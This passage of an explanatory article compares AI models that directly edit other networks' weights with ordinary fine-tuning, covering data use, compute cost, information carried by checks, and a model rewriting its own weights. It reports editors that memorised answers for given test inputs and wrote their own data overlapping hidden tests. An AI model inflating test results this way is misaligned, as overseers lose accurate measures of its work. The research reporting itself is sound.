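A WeightCode session took between 30 and 130 minutes, and sessions on the smaller networks cost $5 to $13 at the prices Anthropic charges outside users. Fine-tuning a network this small on so few pictures takes very little computation. The vision transformer has 3.7 million weights and processes a picture as 65 vectors. By the last section's formula, 1,000 steps, each on all 128 pictures, take about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and eight configurations take about 1.5 × 10¹⁵.

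If the editor uses 100 billion weights per token, for example, it reaches the same total after about 7,400 tokens. A session of half an hour or more very likely uses more than that, so the edit probably took more computation than fine-tuning on the same data would have.

The comparison changes if fine-tuning has to reach the same result. With 4,096 pictures of each kind, 1,000 steps, each using all of them, would take about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or as much as the editor would use for 59,000 tokens. A session could take more or less than that, and training in smaller batches would reduce the computation. Someone would also have to label thousands of pictures.

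The computation used in the session can also be spread over several networks. Li and colleagues reran the noise program on five other vision transformers. Each run took a few minutes and didn't involve the language model. The gain averaged 28.57 points, compared with 20.79 for the best fine-tuning recipe. Unlike the statistics of one network, a program of this kind remains useful for other networks with the same architecture.

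### Sixteen examples and no examples

Skianis and Likas tested language models instead of image classifiers. Their six tasks included finding the opposite of a word, naming a country's capital, translating a word into French and adding 7 to a number. The edited model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, could do these tasks with 16 examples in the prompt, but scored almost zero without them. The editing model received the same 16 examples and had to make Qwen2.5-0.5B do the task with no examples in the prompt.

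Some runs ended before the editor had finished, so Skianis and Likas report accuracy with and without these runs:

| Method | Finished runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 87.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Full fine-tuning with Adam | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| LoRA | 87.9% | 87.9% |

Fable's score rises when unfinished runs count, because they can still leave behind a well-edited model, while Opus's falls clearly below fine-tuning's. Gemini finished only one run in the standard 80 turns, so its figure for finished runs comes from runs with 150 turns. None of the differences between finished edits and fine-tuning remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence is therefore consistent with equal accuracy, at least when the editor finishes.

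But the edits depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Skianis and Likas rewrote the prompts as questions and answers, the accuracy of Fable's edited models fell to 13%. The unedited model with examples in its prompt still scored 89%, and a model with a rank-one change found by gradient descent scored 48%. In another experiment, they showed the editor four wordings and told it that its score would be the average accuracy across them. The average rose from 32% to 78%, while accuracy on the original wording fell from 93% to 84%. The editors had evidently made their earlier changes narrow because the instructions did not reward broader ones. The broader edits also changed far more weights, with a median of 8.7 million.

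Skianis and Likas also looked for differences between the finished edited and fine-tuned models, and found little to distinguish them when run. They compared both kinds with the original model given examples in its prompt. The edited models gave the same answers as the prompted model on 83 to 85% of test items, and the fine-tuned models on 81 to 83%. When the prompted model was wrong, both kinds repeated its mistake about equally often. Their internal activations also shifted in similar directions.

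Skianis and Likas analysed the weights of 87 edits directly and, in 32 of them, found units that combine a detector for the prompt's format with the vector that switches the model to the task. In 37 of 47 sparse edits, the part they could interpret was enough to keep the accuracy. This shows that an editor can leave a more readable change than gradient descent usually does. However, this structure can't be used to test whether a change came from training, because many edits lacked it and someone could train a network to contain it.

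The editors could also work without labels. Gemini received the same 16 inputs without the answers and a sentence describing the task, then wrote the answers itself. The 14 of 18 runs that finished scored 94% on test items, and all 18 together scored 83%. With labels, Gemini scored 87.6% across all runs. Fine-tuning could have used Gemini's answers just as well, so this result is stronger evidence that an editor can supply its own data than that editing needs less data.

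Another version of the experiment gave Gemini the test inputs without their answers. Every edited model scored 100% on those inputs. On other inputs, the models edited for arithmetic still scored 100% and those edited for past tenses scored 87%, but those edited for opposites, capitals or translation scored between 0 and 17%. For tasks with no rule to find, Gemini had stored the answers one by one. Some of the arithmetic edits also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

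### How much information eight checks can carry

WeightCode has a similar experiment on pictures. The editor received the 64 noisy pictures without their labels and could see only the network's predictions for them. Its program reached a net gain of 34.43 points, compared with 32.79 for the session with labels. This result alone may not show that the edit didn't need labelled data.

But the editor still had its 8 checks. In each one, Li and colleagues' software ran a candidate on 4,000 noisy and 4,000 clean pictures, all of them labelled, and returned two numbers. Each number was the count of pictures that the edit had fixed minus the count that it had broken. It could be anything from −4,000 to 4,000, which is 8,001 possible values, and so could carry at most log₂ 8001, or about 13 bits. The limit for the whole session is

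8 × 2 × log₂ 8001 ≈ 207 bits

The labels that Li and colleagues withheld were 64 choices among ten classes. They could carry at most

64 × log₂ 10 ≈ 213 bits

So the checks could in principle have passed on almost as much information as the missing labels. The limit is lower for sessions that use fewer checks. The session that had labels and reached 32.79 used 6 checks, which could have passed on up to about 156 bits.

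The figure of 207 bits is only an upper bound. If the editor could narrow each count to 200 equally likely values in advance, the limit would fall to about 122 bits. The information also differs in kind, since a label gives the answer for one picture and a count measures how well an edit works over thousands. The count may be more useful to an editor with a few good ideas to compare.

This doesn't make the comparison with fine-tuning unfair, because the fine-tuning methods had the same 8 checks. But an editing session with labelled checks still uses data, even if the editor never sees a labelled noisy picture.

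Li and colleagues also removed the checks. They gave the editor one sentence asking for robustness to Gaussian noise, with no pictures, labels or predictions, and scored its program once, after the session. The net gain was 15.10 points. A session with the same sentence and 8 checks gained 9.43 points, but with one session each, the difference may be chance. Both gains fell short of the standard of about 17 points that Li and colleagues had set in advance. Still, the 15-point gain is strong evidence that an edit can help even when the editor sees no task examples during the session.

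### What the editor already knew

The editor used more information than the sentence contained. Claude Opus 5.5 had learned from its own training data what Gaussian noise is, how image networks work and probably how other people had repaired them. In the session that produced the main noise program, nobody told it what was wrong with the pictures, but it correctly identified the kind of noise and estimated its strength almost exactly. One can reasonably ask whether the editor's prior knowledge is a hidden dataset.

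Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who wasn't involved in the MIT work, thinks Astra could probably edit networks only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing (Hindustan Times, *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*). If so, its editing skill came from data too, although that data was about networks in general and not the specific task.

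In the word tasks, much of the editors' apparent advantage came from additional data, which they supplied from prior knowledge. They wrote their own pairs of inputs and answers into their code, and in some runs these covered as much as 98% of the hidden test inputs. When Skianis and Likas allowed only the 16 given examples, Astra's accuracy fell to 81.0%, which is 5.5 to 7.2 points below fine-tuning. Gemini's was 85.8%, within 2.5 points of every fine-tuning method. Skianis and Likas also added the editors' pairs to the fine-tuning data, leaving out any that appeared in the tests. LoRA then reached 90.7%, level with the editors.

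Prior knowledge explains less of the result on noisy pictures. Li and colleagues let fine-tuning use the exact formula for the noise, which the editor didn't have, to generate unlimited noisy versions of its pictures. Without the loss limit, fine-tuning reached a net gain of 32.97, almost the same as the program's 32.79. Within the limit, it still produced no acceptable network. Fine-tuning could learn to handle the noise from the formula, but the program's edits did less harm to performance on clean pictures. The program built a detector into the network and applied the correction almost only where the detector found noise.

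In the symbol-replacing task, the rule was an arbitrary table of symbols that the editor is unlikely to have seen before, and the program installed it from the table alone. The editor's knowledge of neural networks helped it write the edit, but the content of the edit came from the table. Prior knowledge of the answers is a substitute for task data, so it seems a good reason to say that an edit secretly used data about the task. Prior knowledge of how to edit doesn't seem a good reason, because it is closer to knowing how to write a good training program.

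The network being edited can also have been trained in advance to make editing easier. In a pilot study, Ropinski and Kranz noticed that Claude mostly made rank-one changes to the output layer, based on the difference between pictures that should change class and pictures that should keep their class. They wrote this edit as a formula and trained new networks to work well with it by backpropagating through the simulated edit. In one of the harder tests, correcting a confusion between two classes, this training raised Astra's score from 0.46 to 0.79 on a scale that combines success and side effects. In four of the nine settings, ordinary networks were already easy to edit and the extra training added little on average. The edits used no gradients, but their success depended partly on earlier training that did.

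### A model that edits itself

In most of these experiments, a strong model edits a much weaker one, so it could be passing on knowledge that the weaker model lacks. A model can't do this in the same way when it edits a copy of itself. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a model with 27 billion weights measured its own internal states, edited the places where it found a difference and kept only the changes that its tests supported. It improved its own performance on problems and also repaired a copy in which someone had overwritten a block of weights with noise. For the repair, the model had information that some values were corrupted, but not which ones.

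Smaller models in the same family couldn't do this. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion made themselves worse. Yao notes that 5 of the study's 8 sessions were withdrawn, so even the largest model's success calls for some caution. The tests also gave the model feedback about the task, so self-editing doesn't avoid the data criterion. But if the result holds up, it is closer to what DragonGod asked about than GPT-6 Astra editing a model thousands of times smaller.
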